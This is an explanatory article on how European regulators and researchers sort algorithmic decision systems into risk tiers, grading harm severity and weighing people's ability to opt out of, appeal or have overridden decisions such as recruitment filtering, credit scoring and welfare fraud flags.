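# Risk tiers for algorithmic systems in Europe: severity of harm and the ability to contest decisions

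## What are risk tiers, and what does it mean to contest a decision?

A risk tier is a class of systems that carries its own set of legal duties, ranging from none to an outright ban. European lawmakers and researchers use tiers to regulate algorithmic decision systems, which are software that makes or informs decisions by scoring, ranking or classifying people or cases. Banks use such software to judge loan applications, welfare agencies to select claims for fraud checks, and shops to predict what a customer might buy. Arguments over which tier a system belongs in tend to focus on severity and contestability. Severity covers how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo. Contestability is how far the affected person can avoid, challenge or reverse the decision. The affected person is the one the decision is about, who is often not the user of the system.

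### From application to rejection

*How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, by Krafft, Zweig and König, describes algorithmic decision systems from the standpoint of the people they evaluate. The software follows fixed instructions to turn information about a person into a single value. This may be a score, such as the risk that a borrower will default, or a category, such as a type of consumer. The value then feeds into a decision, with or without a human in between.

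In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how a recruitment filter typically works. An applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's software searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives it a score or rank. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An applicant who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at the application.

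In an expert system, people write the scoring rules by hand as a decision tree. In a machine-learning system, one algorithm derives the rules from past cases, such as records of whom the employer hired, and a second, usually quite simple algorithm applies them to each new applicant. Krafft and colleagues consider the first algorithm the core of the system. This is also where old discrimination can enter, because if an employer passed over a certain group for years, the records contain that pattern, and the software may learn to give members of the group lower scores.

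Automated filtering appeals to employers largely because they receive so many applications. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee and graduate roles. Many employers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count the result of this kind of filter as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate.

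### Why duties vary with risk

A service that picks out clothes for its customers may work in much the same way as a recruitment filter, learning from past cases and scoring new ones. But a bad score has different consequences in each, and this is the main reason for not applying one rule to everything. Krafft and colleagues argue that uniform regulation would be too restrictive for some uses and too weak for others. They start from the premise that society wants effective control with as few resources as possible. Inspecting training data, auditing a model and making its individual outputs traceable all take money and expertise. That effort is hard to justify for clothing recommendations but easy to justify for software that looks for breast cancer in scans, where a missed tumour can kill and a false alarm can end in a needless mastectomy.

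When the European Commission drafted its AI law, its options included a voluntary labelling scheme, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk applications only, and binding requirements for all AI (*Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report*, 2021). The Commission preferred binding requirements for high-risk applications, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The usual slogan for this approach is "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules", which the law professor Martin Ebers reports in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* as the principle the EU's law is claimed to follow.

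That law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies across the European Union. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk and places CV-sorting software on the high-risk level. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant is neither, although the Act lists affected persons in the Union among those to whom it applies. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital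 Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment kept the risk-based approach and mainly moved deadlines, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

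### Opt-out, appeal and override

Suppose the recruitment filter is about to reject a well-qualified applicant. Three different powers could save the application.

An opt-out lets the applicant refuse the system or switch to an alternative, for instance by asking at the outset for a human to assess the application. An appeal lets the applicant have the decision reviewed and changed after the employer has made it. In the UK, the ICO tells jobseekers that they may contest a decision made without a real person involved, explain their point of view and ask for a human to take a second look. An override lets the recruiter who works with the system reject or correct its output before it takes effect.

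People often treat an operator's override and an affected person's appeal as the same thing. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) points out that "contestability" in the research literature can refer to challenges by human operators, by the people a decision concerns and by third parties. The broad usage makes some sense, since an override can reverse a bad decision just as an appeal can. But an override helps a job applicant only if the recruiter chooses to use it, and the applicant may never learn that the recruiter had the choice.

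Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, distinguish an opt-out, which is a form of exit, from an appeal, which is a form of voice. The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman. They add that a nominal human in the loop gives the applicant nothing to invoke, and that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are meant to check.

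It also matters which applications the human sees. In one of the hiring designs that Wang and colleagues describe, the AI makes suggestions about applicants and a human decides. In another, the AI screens the applicants and a human decides among those who passed. Under the second design, nobody looks at the applicants the AI turned away, so nobody can override a wrongful rejection. Real employers seem to run into this problem. The ICO found that some may be describing tools as decision support when the tools in fact make the decisions, and that the tension between speed and meaningful human involvement was strongest when rejecting candidates. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. The evidence comes from a little over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, so it cannot give a rate for the whole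 economy, and volunteers are probably more careful than other employers.

Letting a human override the software can even make a decision harder to appeal. When software alone makes the decision, an applicant can show that the decision was wrong by showing that the software was wrong. When a human has the final say, that is not enough, because the human may have used discretion to make up for faults in the software's recommendation. The applicant also has to work out how the human used the recommendation. For this reason, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability only for fully automated decisions.

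To appeal, people have to know that there was a decision, have some idea of the reasons for it, and know where to complain. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) draws on reports of American states that used algorithms and failed on each of these counts. People could still go to court in principle, but cost, time and ignorance of their rights can stop them. Opting out takes less paperwork but requires a real alternative. A jobseeker can apply elsewhere, but many employers filter applications in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite a survey by Fuller and colleagues (2021) of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Among the executives whose companies had recruitment software, over nine in ten said that it sifted or ranked candidates.

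Wang and colleagues tested whether people subject to algorithmic decisions care about these distinctions. They asked 1,919 American jobseekers to choose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they came with an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit. Offering an appeal raised the chance that a respondent would choose a system by about 16 percentage points, and offering an opt-out raised it by about 13. Putting a human in charge of the decision raised it by about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

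More surprisingly, the value respondents placed on the appeal and on the opt-out barely changed across the three error rates. If people wanted an appeal only to fix mistakes, they should want it more from a system that makes more of them. Respondents may care about standing and respect as well as accuracy. They may also have doubted that an appeal would work at a company whose software errs so often. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it recorded choices in a hypothetical task where every safeguard was free. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that contestability matters only because it makes harm less likely, which is the only role it could have if risk is defined as probability and severity.

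### A shopper and a benefits claimant

People can be free to leave a service even when they have no way to appeal its decisions. Krafft and colleagues give the example of a clothes service whose algorithm matches clothes to a customer's tastes. The company sends a batch, and the customer keeps what she likes and returns the rest at little or no cost. She can tell whether the algorithm did well by looking at the clothes, without an expert's help. If it keeps doing badly, she can go to a competitor, and the company knows this. There is no appeals procedure, and she would gain little from one. Krafft and colleagues think that market pressure is enough here and that the law can leave such a service mostly alone.

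A benefits claimant, by contrast, cannot take her claim to another state, and she can avoid the system only by giving up the benefit. Krafft and colleagues treat state systems as a special case because people may be unable to opt out even formally, which makes them highly dependent on the system. The French family benefits agency, the CAF, has an algorithm that flags possible welfare fraud. Schmude and colleagues described it to 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI and asked them to consider a fictional claimant whom it had flagged. Such a claimant may be able to appeal. The experts distinguished judicial from non-judicial channels, and challenges by one person from challenges by a group. A caseworker may also be able to dismiss the flag before the agency acts on it, but the claimant cannot make the caseworker do so.

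### Should contestability lower the tier, or should the tier require it?

If an affected person can easily escape or reverse a decision, the system seems less dangerous, and there is a case for putting it in a lower tier. Krafft and colleagues reason this way. Their scheme is one of several that combine the possible harm with the person's dependence on the system, and it counts the ability to switch as reducing risk. On this view, contestability is a fact about the situation that the regulator considers when choosing the tier.

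A second view is that the graver the decision, the stronger the claim to be able to contest it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports the legal scholar Almada's argument that a system contestable by design must at least let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention. On this view, contestability is a duty, and meeting it does not make the decision less grave. The AI Act is closer to this view, since it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a CV-ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters may review and override every recommendation, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. They also classify a system that assigns civil servants to posts as high-risk, even though appeals are possible. Yet a tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers falls outside the high-risk list, partly because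 the couriers can ignore it without penalty, so the freedom to refuse does seem to matter in borderline cases.

The two views cannot simply be combined. Suppose a high tier obliges an employer to offer an appeal, and offering an appeal moves a system into a lower tier. Once the employer complies, the system drops a tier and the duty to offer the appeal disappears. A regulator can avoid this loop by ignoring safeguards when it sets the tier, but then it treats a service that people can freely leave like one that they cannot. Or it can count safeguards, but then it must check that they work, because a company that can escape burdensome duties by adding an appeals form has a strong reason to add the form and little reason to answer the appeals. Another difficulty is practical, because the provider sells one recruitment filter to many employers, and the employer largely decides whether an applicant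 can ask for a human instead.

The powers to opt out, appeal and override may well differ in how far they justify a lower tier. An opt-out is the strongest reason to lower a tier, because it works before any harm occurs and, where there is competition, puts pressure on the company to do better. An appeal begins only after the decision has gone against someone, who may by then have lost the job to another applicant or gone months without a benefit. An override might prevent the harm altogether, but the affected person must rely on the organisation whose decision they would want to contest.

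## How is the severity of a possible harm graded?

The usual test for grading harm to people's rights comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The test was written for companies, which judge the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people suffer it, and irremediable character is the extent to which those people cannot be restored to their earlier position. A company that cannot deal with every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable.

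There is no set method for combining the three, and an impact can be severe on just one of them. A wrongful conviction is grave even if it affects one person, while a small error in a benefits formula can matter because it affects a million households. *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, by the European non-profit law centre ECNL, traces the AI Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights to these principles.

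### How HUDERIA applies the test to AI

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts the UN test to AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its voluntary method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

An assessment begins with the system's purpose, the sector it operates in, the data behind it, how far humans intervene and whom it might affect. For each group of people, the assessors then rate each possible harm by its scale, scope and reversibility, which together make up its severity, and by its probability. If serious risks emerge, the assessors may consult the people at risk, repeat the ratings in more depth and draw up a plan to reduce the harm and provide remedies. They can stop early if they find nothing significant, and they can also conclude that nobody should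 build the system.

Much of what HUDERIA adds to the UN test concerns differences between people. Assessors consider what proportion of a group a system harms as well as the total number of victims, because people on low incomes may be heavily exposed to a model that allocates benefits even if they are a small part of the population. How reversible a harm is also varies from person to person. A claimant without savings could lose her flat after a month's delay in a housing payment that may be a nuisance to someone with savings. Scope includes how long the effects last and whether they accumulate across systems. A rejection by one recruitment filter does more damage if other employers use similar filters.

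In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe does not specify how assessors should combine the four ratings. They may use numbers, a matrix or a set of rules, as long as they consider both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many. This makes HUDERIA easy to fit into different legal systems, but two agencies could follow it faithfully and still assign the same algorithmic system to different levels.

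### The German pyramid

In July 2018 Germany's federal government asked a new advisory body, the Data Ethics Commission, to propose rules for data and algorithms within a year. The commission's 2019 opinion sorts algorithmic systems into a pyramid of five levels, which the commission wanted the EU to adopt in a regulation. A system's level depends on its "criticality", which combines how severe a harm could be with how likely it is. The proposal has no formula for multiplying the two.

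| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the Data Ethics Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; only the quality rules that apply to any product |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, and checks by regulators after the system is in use |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possible approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stronger transparency, such as publishing the factors and their weights, and possibly a live interface for constant oversight |
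| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban |

The clothes service from the previous section would presumably be on level 1, or on level 2 if its profiling could embarrass customers. Higher levels are harder to assign because there are no clear boundaries between "some", "significant" and "serious" harm. The Data Ethics Commission recommended that lawmakers develop a single set of criteria for assigning levels.

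Its account of severity is broader than a count of victims. It includes the importance of the rights at stake, losses that are hard to express in money, and damage to society that may exceed the sum of the damage to individuals. Likelihood, in turn, depends on the complexity of the decision, its effects, how reversible those effects are, and the algorithm's role in making it. The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three such roles:

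- In an algorithm-based decision, a human decides with the help of information from an algorithm. A recruiter might read every application and look at the score as one piece of evidence.
- In an algorithm-driven decision, a human still decides, but the output restricts the human's real freedom to do so. A recruiter with 10,000 applications and two days to read them might open only those at the top of the ranking.
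- In an algorithm-determined decision, the consequence follows automatically, as when software rejects everyone below a threshold.

The middle category is useful because it describes a human who has the power to override the software but can seldom use it. The Data Ethics Commission argued that algorithm-based and algorithm-driven systems may influence people's lives almost as much as fully automatic ones, and it wanted additional protection against both. It also thought that criticality might depend on whether the state or a private company runs the system, and on the company's market power. Both factors affect how easily a person can go elsewhere, so the pyramid takes some account of dependence, though it has no separate axis for it.

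### Rating each right separately

A single level for a whole system can conceal which right is at risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method that avoids this. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, wrote the note for the European Commission's research directorate to help applicants for EU research funding and the experts who review the ethics of their proposals. The note creates no legal duties, but it may carry some weight in practice because reviewers are supposed to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

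Many researchers already carry out a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. In theory the assessment should also cover other rights, but Mantelero argues that in practice assessors tend to explain everything in terms of data protection and give other rights little attention. For example, a biased medical model might lead to worse treatment for some patients even if their records are secure.

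His method starts with planning and scoping. The assessors describe the system and its setting, identify the people it could affect and list the rights at stake. An annex gives examples drawn from 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each right, the assessors then consider how likely a harm is, how many of the people concerned it could reach, how grave it would be and how much effort it would take to undo. They use four levels: low, medium, high and very high.

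The ratings combine in pairs, in a sequence set out in DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a closely related form from a Catalan network of data protection officers. Probability and exposure (the share of people the harm could reach) produce a rating for likelihood. Gravity and the effort to undo the harm produce a rating for severity. These two ratings produce an overall rating for the right being assessed. The assessors then choose measures to reduce the risk and rate the right again to see how much risk remains.

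The UN test counts the number of victims as part of severity, whereas here a higher number raises likelihood. The overall rating is the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who ranks harms by severity alone, because a harm to ten people would rank the same as an equally grave harm to ten thousand.

The assessors do not assign a numerical score or average across rights. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, instead combines a questionnaire with a matrix and gives each right a number. The team, which includes academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, tested the method on a lending system called LoanLens. Numbers make it easier to compare many systems and to track one over time, which a large bank may well want, but they also suggest more precision than the underlying judgements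 can support.

An organisation can already try Mantelero's general approach with free software. In October 2026, the Catalan Data Protection Authority released a desktop program that guides users from a description of their system to four ratings for each right, and then to the remaining risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Mantelero led the working group behind the program's model. The authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) presents the model as a way to comply with Article 27 of the AI Act and lists four use cases among its materials.

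### The coming duty under Article 27

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire these deployers will have to complete. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, anyone may comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test the draft on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers must use it, report the results to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act), and update the information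 if something relevant changes.

The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1). Under that provision, a deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, and what specific harms they face. It also describes how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The provision has no scale for grading the harms. Mantelero's four levels could provide one, although Rijo points out that the research for his note dates from early 2024 and does not take into account the 2026 amendments.

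A deployer carries out the assessment because the Act already classes the system as high-risk, and the system would stay in that tier even with a "low" rating for every right. The grade mainly affects what the deployer does next.

### A credit score, step by step

Suppose a bank uses software to score applicants for consumer loans. The software was trained on data about the bank's past customers, few of whom had recently moved to the country. The assessors identify three rights at stake: non-discrimination, consumer protection and the protection of personal data. The ratings that follow are illustrative, since a real bank would need evidence about its own applicants.

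For non-discrimination, the assessors rate the probability of harm as high, because the software has data on few people like the new arrivals and may treat a short credit history as a bad one. Exposure is also high, because most new arrivals have short histories, so the likelihood of harm is high. Gravity is high because a refusal can prevent someone from buying the car she needs for work. The effort to undo the harm is high too, because she must find out why the bank refused her, collect evidence from abroad and persuade someone to look at it. Severity is therefore high, and so is the overall rating.

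For consumer protection, the assessors choose medium throughout, because some applicants may receive worse terms than they should but can compare offers from other lenders. For personal data, they choose low throughout, because the bank's records contain few errors and its staff correct them quickly. The average of these two ratings and the high rating for discrimination would be medium, so the bank could report a medium-risk system without showing the high risk of discrimination.

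Because the ratings are kept apart, the bank has to deal with the discrimination itself. It might accept rent payment records as evidence of reliability, which would lower the probability of a wrongful refusal. It might also give refused applicants a caseworker who can reopen the file within two days, which would lower the effort needed to reverse a wrongful refusal. The assessors then rate non-discrimination again. They should lower a rating only if they have reason to think the measure works, for example because caseworkers change decisions when applicants bring new evidence.

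### Is harm to a right measurable?

Engineers can count how often a machine part fails and how many injuries follow, but nobody has a comparable count for lost dignity or unequal treatment, and the same decision may hurt one person far more than another. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) accepts much of this. He argues that effects on rights need case-by-case evaluation and that product safety standards fit them badly, but he thinks a common approach to measurement is possible.

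One can defend such an approach on the grounds that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. An assessor who rates one harm "high" and another "medium" needs good reasons for ranking the first above the second, but she need not know how much worse it is. People often give such reasons. A court, for example, can explain why a prison sentence is more severe than a fine without converting both into a common unit.

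This defence also explains why averaging the ratings is a mistake. Suppose one system is rated very high for one right and low for another, while a second system is rated high for both. If the four levels are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second system looks worse. Scoring them 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps the levels in the same order, but the averages become 4.5 and 4, so the first system looks worse. Nothing in the ratings shows which set of numbers is right.

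But even without numbers, someone has to decide whether a low probability with very high exposure is worse than a medium probability with medium exposure. Whoever draws up a table of words settles this by fiat, just as they would with numbers. The defence is most convincing when one harm is at least as bad as another on all four ratings and worse on one. In other cases, the ranking depends partly on who drew up the table.

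Ratings also need to be more consistent when they set legal tiers than when they only rank harms, because a regulator can attach duties to "high" only if different organisations mean roughly the same thing by it. That consistency is doubtful. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess these risks systematically. Rijo reports that the Catalan regulator warns users of its program that the results depend on what they enter. An organisation that assesses its own system also has an interest in choosing "medium" over "high". And a ranking cannot show that a harm is acceptable, since unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if it ranks last.

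### Counting reversibility twice

The UN test, HUDERIA and Mantelero's method already count how hard a harm is to undo as part of its severity. The Data Ethics Commission lists reversibility under likelihood instead, but it still affects the level. This is a problem for schemes that put harm on one axis and the affected person's dependence on the decision on another, because contestability includes the chance to reverse a decision.

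Assessors can count the same appeal procedure twice when they rate both severity and dependence. For example, two banks might use the same credit-scoring software, but only the first reopens a refused application if the applicant objects, and it does so within two days. Assessors may give the first bank a lower severity rating because a wrongful refusal there is easier to undo. If they also give it a lower dependence rating because its customers can appeal, the first bank could end up two steps below the second when the appeal justified only one.

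Harm can be hard to undo even when people can contest the decision that caused it, because reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. For example, a bank may approve a mortgage on appeal after the seller has sold the house to someone else. Harm can also be reversible when the people affected cannot contest the decision. Customers may have no way to contest an unfair price that an algorithm charged them, but a regulator can later order the company to refund the money with interest.

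Such a scheme may count other things twice besides reversibility. An opt-out reduces the number of people exposed to a system, and an override by an attentive caseworker reduces the probability that an error reaches anyone. In Mantelero's method, both would lower the likelihood of harm, while an appeal would lower the effort needed to undo it. Opt-outs, overrides and appeals could therefore each affect the harm rating before anyone considers the second axis.

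One solution is to rate harm as if nobody could opt out, appeal or override the decision, and to consider those powers only on the second axis. Reversibility would then cover only the damage that remains after a decision has changed, such as the lost house. Another is to keep a single axis and treat the powers as measures that reduce risk, as in the second round of ratings for the credit score. This is simpler, but a grave decision with a good appeals procedure may receive the same grade as a milder decision with none. A regulator who wanted to know whether the appeals procedure worked could not then tell the two apart by their grades.

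A second axis for the ability to contest decisions may still measure something that severity leaves out. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to think that people want a say in decisions for reasons other than correcting errors. If they do, an assessor can credit a system for giving people that say without counting reversibility twice.

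## How do two-axis matrices combine harm with a person's dependence on the decision?

A two-axis matrix places a system on a grid according to two ratings, with stricter rules towards one corner. In 2020 and 2021, four groups of researchers in Germany proposed such matrices for algorithmic decision systems, each with an axis that covers the harm a system could do. But the groups chose different second axes, and they disagree about whether an opt-out, an appeal or an override should count.

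Krafft and Zweig (2019) set out an earlier version in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, written for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. They argued that competition can partly replace regulation. Systems need less outside control when there are more rival systems for the same question and when people can more easily switch between them or use several at once.

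### Agency loss

Krafft and colleagues developed this idea with principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal relies on an agent to do something for her, but the agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the work. For example, someone selling a house wants the best price, while her estate agent may prefer a quick sale. Agency loss is the difference between what the agent does and what it would do if it met the principal's legitimate expectations.

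In the matrix, the affected person is the principal. The agent is the algorithmic decision system, together with the people who commission, design and run it. A job applicant is a principal in this sense even though she never asked the employer's software to do anything for her. Krafft and colleagues argue that people can have legitimate expectations without having delegated anything. The applicant has no right to the job, but she can expect the software not to mark her down because of her sex.

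She will find it hard to check because she may not know the system's aim, how well it works or what information about her it uses, and she cannot watch it process thousands of applications. These gaps allow the system to depart from her expectations without anyone intending it. Krafft and colleagues point out that a cancer-detection system can learn an undesirable rule even if its makers want exactly what the patients want.

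The harm axis measures how bad the consequences of agency loss would be. Krafft and colleagues count only the bad decisions that a better system would have avoided, since human decision-makers make mistakes too. The rating rises with the gravity of the decision, the number of people it affects and the damage to society as a whole.

Assessors can easily miss damage to society if they look only at individuals. Krafft and Zweig give the example of airline seating. In a survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra sat apart from others in their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. This was an annoyance for each passenger, but a Royal Aeronautical Society study found that in an evacuation, separated family members head for one another, sometimes against the escape route, and can seriously delay everyone else.

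The second axis, the scope for agency loss, takes the place that probability has in an ordinary risk calculation. Krafft and colleagues prefer "scope" because the exact probabilities are often unknown. An assessor has to answer four questions:

- Can people switch to another system? Shoppers usually can, while benefits claimants cannot.
- Can people judge the output themselves? A shopper can see whether a coat suits her, but an applicant cannot see whether her rejection was fair.
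- Is the system complex enough to behave unexpectedly, for instance by learning a rule that nobody foresaw?
- Does the system run without human review? Full automation removes the last chance for someone to notice a mistake.

The answers affect one another, and there is no formula for combining them. The ability to switch puts pressure on a company only if customers can tell when they should leave. A patient could easily switch skin-cancer apps, but if she cannot tell which ones miss tumours, her freedom to leave does little to make them more accurate.

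### From clothes to weapons

The two ratings together place a system in one of five classes. Krafft and colleagues describe the classes through examples and set no hard thresholds, because they think regulators must still examine each case.

The clothes service from the first section is in class 0 because it can do only negligible harm and leaves little scope for agency loss. The law imposes few or no special duties on this class and relies on competition, which Krafft and colleagues call market accountability.

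The example for class 1 is advertisement placement on a search engine, where a provider might favour its own products. One biased advertisement does almost no harm, but millions of them distort competition. Users cannot detect the bias because they do not know what an unbiased selection would look like over many searches. They also have few other search engines to turn to. The provider's duty is outcome accountability, which means disclosing basic information about the system and allowing black-box testing, in which testers enter many inputs and study the outputs without seeing the system's inner workings.

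Recruitment software is in class 2 because a rejection matters a good deal to the applicant and the software may discriminate without anyone noticing. Krafft and colleagues also put social networks that filter information for millions of people in this class, since they can damage public debate. Class 2 calls for objective-based accountability, which means that outsiders can verify the system's objective and whether the system meets a standard such as a fairness requirement. They may need to inspect the training data and the statistical model. This kind of check hardly works on people, because outsiders cannot inspect a person's motives directly.

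Cancer detection belongs in class 3, where a single mistake can be fatal. Process accountability requires a thorough audit of the data, the learning procedure and the tests, much like the validation of an aircraft's autopilot. Auditors should be able to trace individual decisions afterwards, and regulators may have to permit only models that people can interpret. An audit cannot determine which standard the system should meet, however. For example, someone still has to decide whether a court's risk score should err towards detaining people who would not reoffend or towards releasing people who would.

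In class 4, society does not allow the system at all. Krafft and colleagues have in mind systems that could cause intolerable harm and that leave considerable room for unintended behaviour, perhaps because they are barely predictable and only work efficiently without human review. Their examples are lethal autonomous weapons and, more tentatively, targeted political advertising. They leave open exactly where the line should be drawn.

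The examples become more harmful and, broadly, harder to escape or check as the class rises. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that the examples do not cover every combination. None is a system that could do grave harm but is easy to leave, or one that does trivial harm but is impossible to avoid. A second axis would make the most difference in those cases.

### When the employer is the state

Suppose a chain of private schools ranks applicants for teaching posts with software trained on its past hiring. A staff member checks the rankings before rejecting anyone. A good teacher who is wrongly rejected misses out on a job, which is a significant but not catastrophic harm.

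Rejected applicants can try several other school chains in the region, which limits the scope for agency loss. The check by a member of staff limits it further. But applicants cannot tell whether the ranking was fair, and the software may have learned a rule that nobody intended. The scope is therefore notable but not extreme, and the system belongs in class 2. The chain would have to let outsiders verify that the ranking does not penalise, say, applicants who took time off to raise children.

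If a state agency that fills every teaching post in the region replaced the private chain, with the same software, training data and human check, a rejected teacher could no longer apply to another employer unless she moved away or changed profession. The scope for agency loss would therefore be larger. Krafft and colleagues say that a rise on one axis alone makes stricter regulation more suitable. The system would move up, plausibly to class 3, although without fixed thresholds an assessor could argue that it only moves to the top of class 2. In class 3, the agency would have to be able to reconstruct how the software ranked a particular teacher, and it might have to give up a model that nobody can interpret.

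The rating depends more on the lack of another employer than on the state's involvement. If the agency were hiring accountants, who can also work for private firms, the state's involvement would barely change the rating. An assessor who raises both the harm and dependence ratings because there is no other employer counts the same monopoly twice.

### Control, switching and redress

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) builds on the matrix by Krafft and Zweig. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, and Krafft was a member. The report's harm axis covers effects on fundamental rights and social justice, the number of people affected, and the impact on society. The group rejects multiplying damage by probability, arguing that this would equate the risk of going out without an umbrella before a storm with the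 risk of a nuclear accident.

The other axis is dependence on the decision, which has three main factors. Switchability is whether a person can change to another system or avoid the algorithmic decision. Redress is whether a decision can be challenged or corrected, and how long that takes. Control is whether a human meaningfully screens the system's output before it takes effect. These factors correspond closely to opt-out, appeal and override.

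Control and override do not match exactly, however. In the group's example of control, an online shopper decides whether to buy a recommended item, so the affected person makes the final decision. A job applicant has no such choice, even if a recruiter can ignore the ranking. An assessor who gives both cases the same rating for control will therefore overstate the applicant's independence.

The group places one recommendation algorithm at five points on the matrix to show that the use matters more than the technology. The five uses are selecting clothing advertisements, search results, job advertisements, election advertisements, and access to medicines or therapies. Harm and dependence are low for clothing advertisements and high for access to medicines.

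The five classes resemble those of Krafft and colleagues. Class 0, which the group expects to contain most systems, has no duties. In class 1, the operator must provide an interface for black-box testing and explain how the system fits into the decision process. In class 2, the operator must also disclose the input data to an audience chosen by the regulator and make its claims about quality verifiable. Class 3 permits only decisions that humans can understand, and experts must be able to verify all the information within a reasonable time. This class includes systems that operate without the knowledge of the people affected, which makes sense because people cannot leave or challenge a system they don't know about. Systems in class 4 are banned.

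The group also proposed an ethics label with grades such as A to G for six values, including privacy, justice and transparency. A system keeps the same label wherever it is used, but its risk class depends on the use. Software that predicts reoffending would carry the same grades in a parole hearing as in planning support for a released prisoner. A regulator might then require class 2 systems to have at least a B for every value.

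A developer whose system would fall into class 4 can redesign it to reduce the harm, the dependence or both until it qualifies for class 3. In principle, a better appeals procedure could help make a forbidden system permissible.

### Room for action

Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, published the third matrix in 2021 in response to the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, by Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and co-authors, combines possible harm to human life and other important legal interests, including protection from discrimination, with the individual's freedom of action.

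The harm axis here includes likelihood, which depends on how many people use the system and how often, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and whether users can contain it before it spreads to connected systems. Freedom of action has seven aspects. Four come from the Commission's proposal: the person's dependence on the outcome, her vulnerability, whether the outcome is reversible, and whether legal remedies are available and effective. Heesen and colleagues added the structure of the market, the ability to opt out of the system or configure it, and the ability to make such choices in practice. A person may be unable to use an opt-out if she lacks information or if the settings are too complex to understand.

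According to acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), a summary by the German academy of science and engineering, the degree of automation matters in stock trading, where software may sell shares automatically or only recommend a sale to their owner. Heesen and colleagues mention high-frequency trading as a case where the software decides and acts too fast for users to intervene. The owner of a smart refrigerator that orders food can have intermediate control, either approving each order or letting it buy within limits on quantity or price.

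The owner of the shares both uses the software and is affected by it. In many other cases these are different people, and Heesen and colleagues distinguish a doctor who uses a system from the patient it affects. Yet several of their criteria refer to what users can do. If assessors apply these criteria literally, a diagnostic system could get a lower rating because the doctor is free to configure it, even though the patient has no choice.

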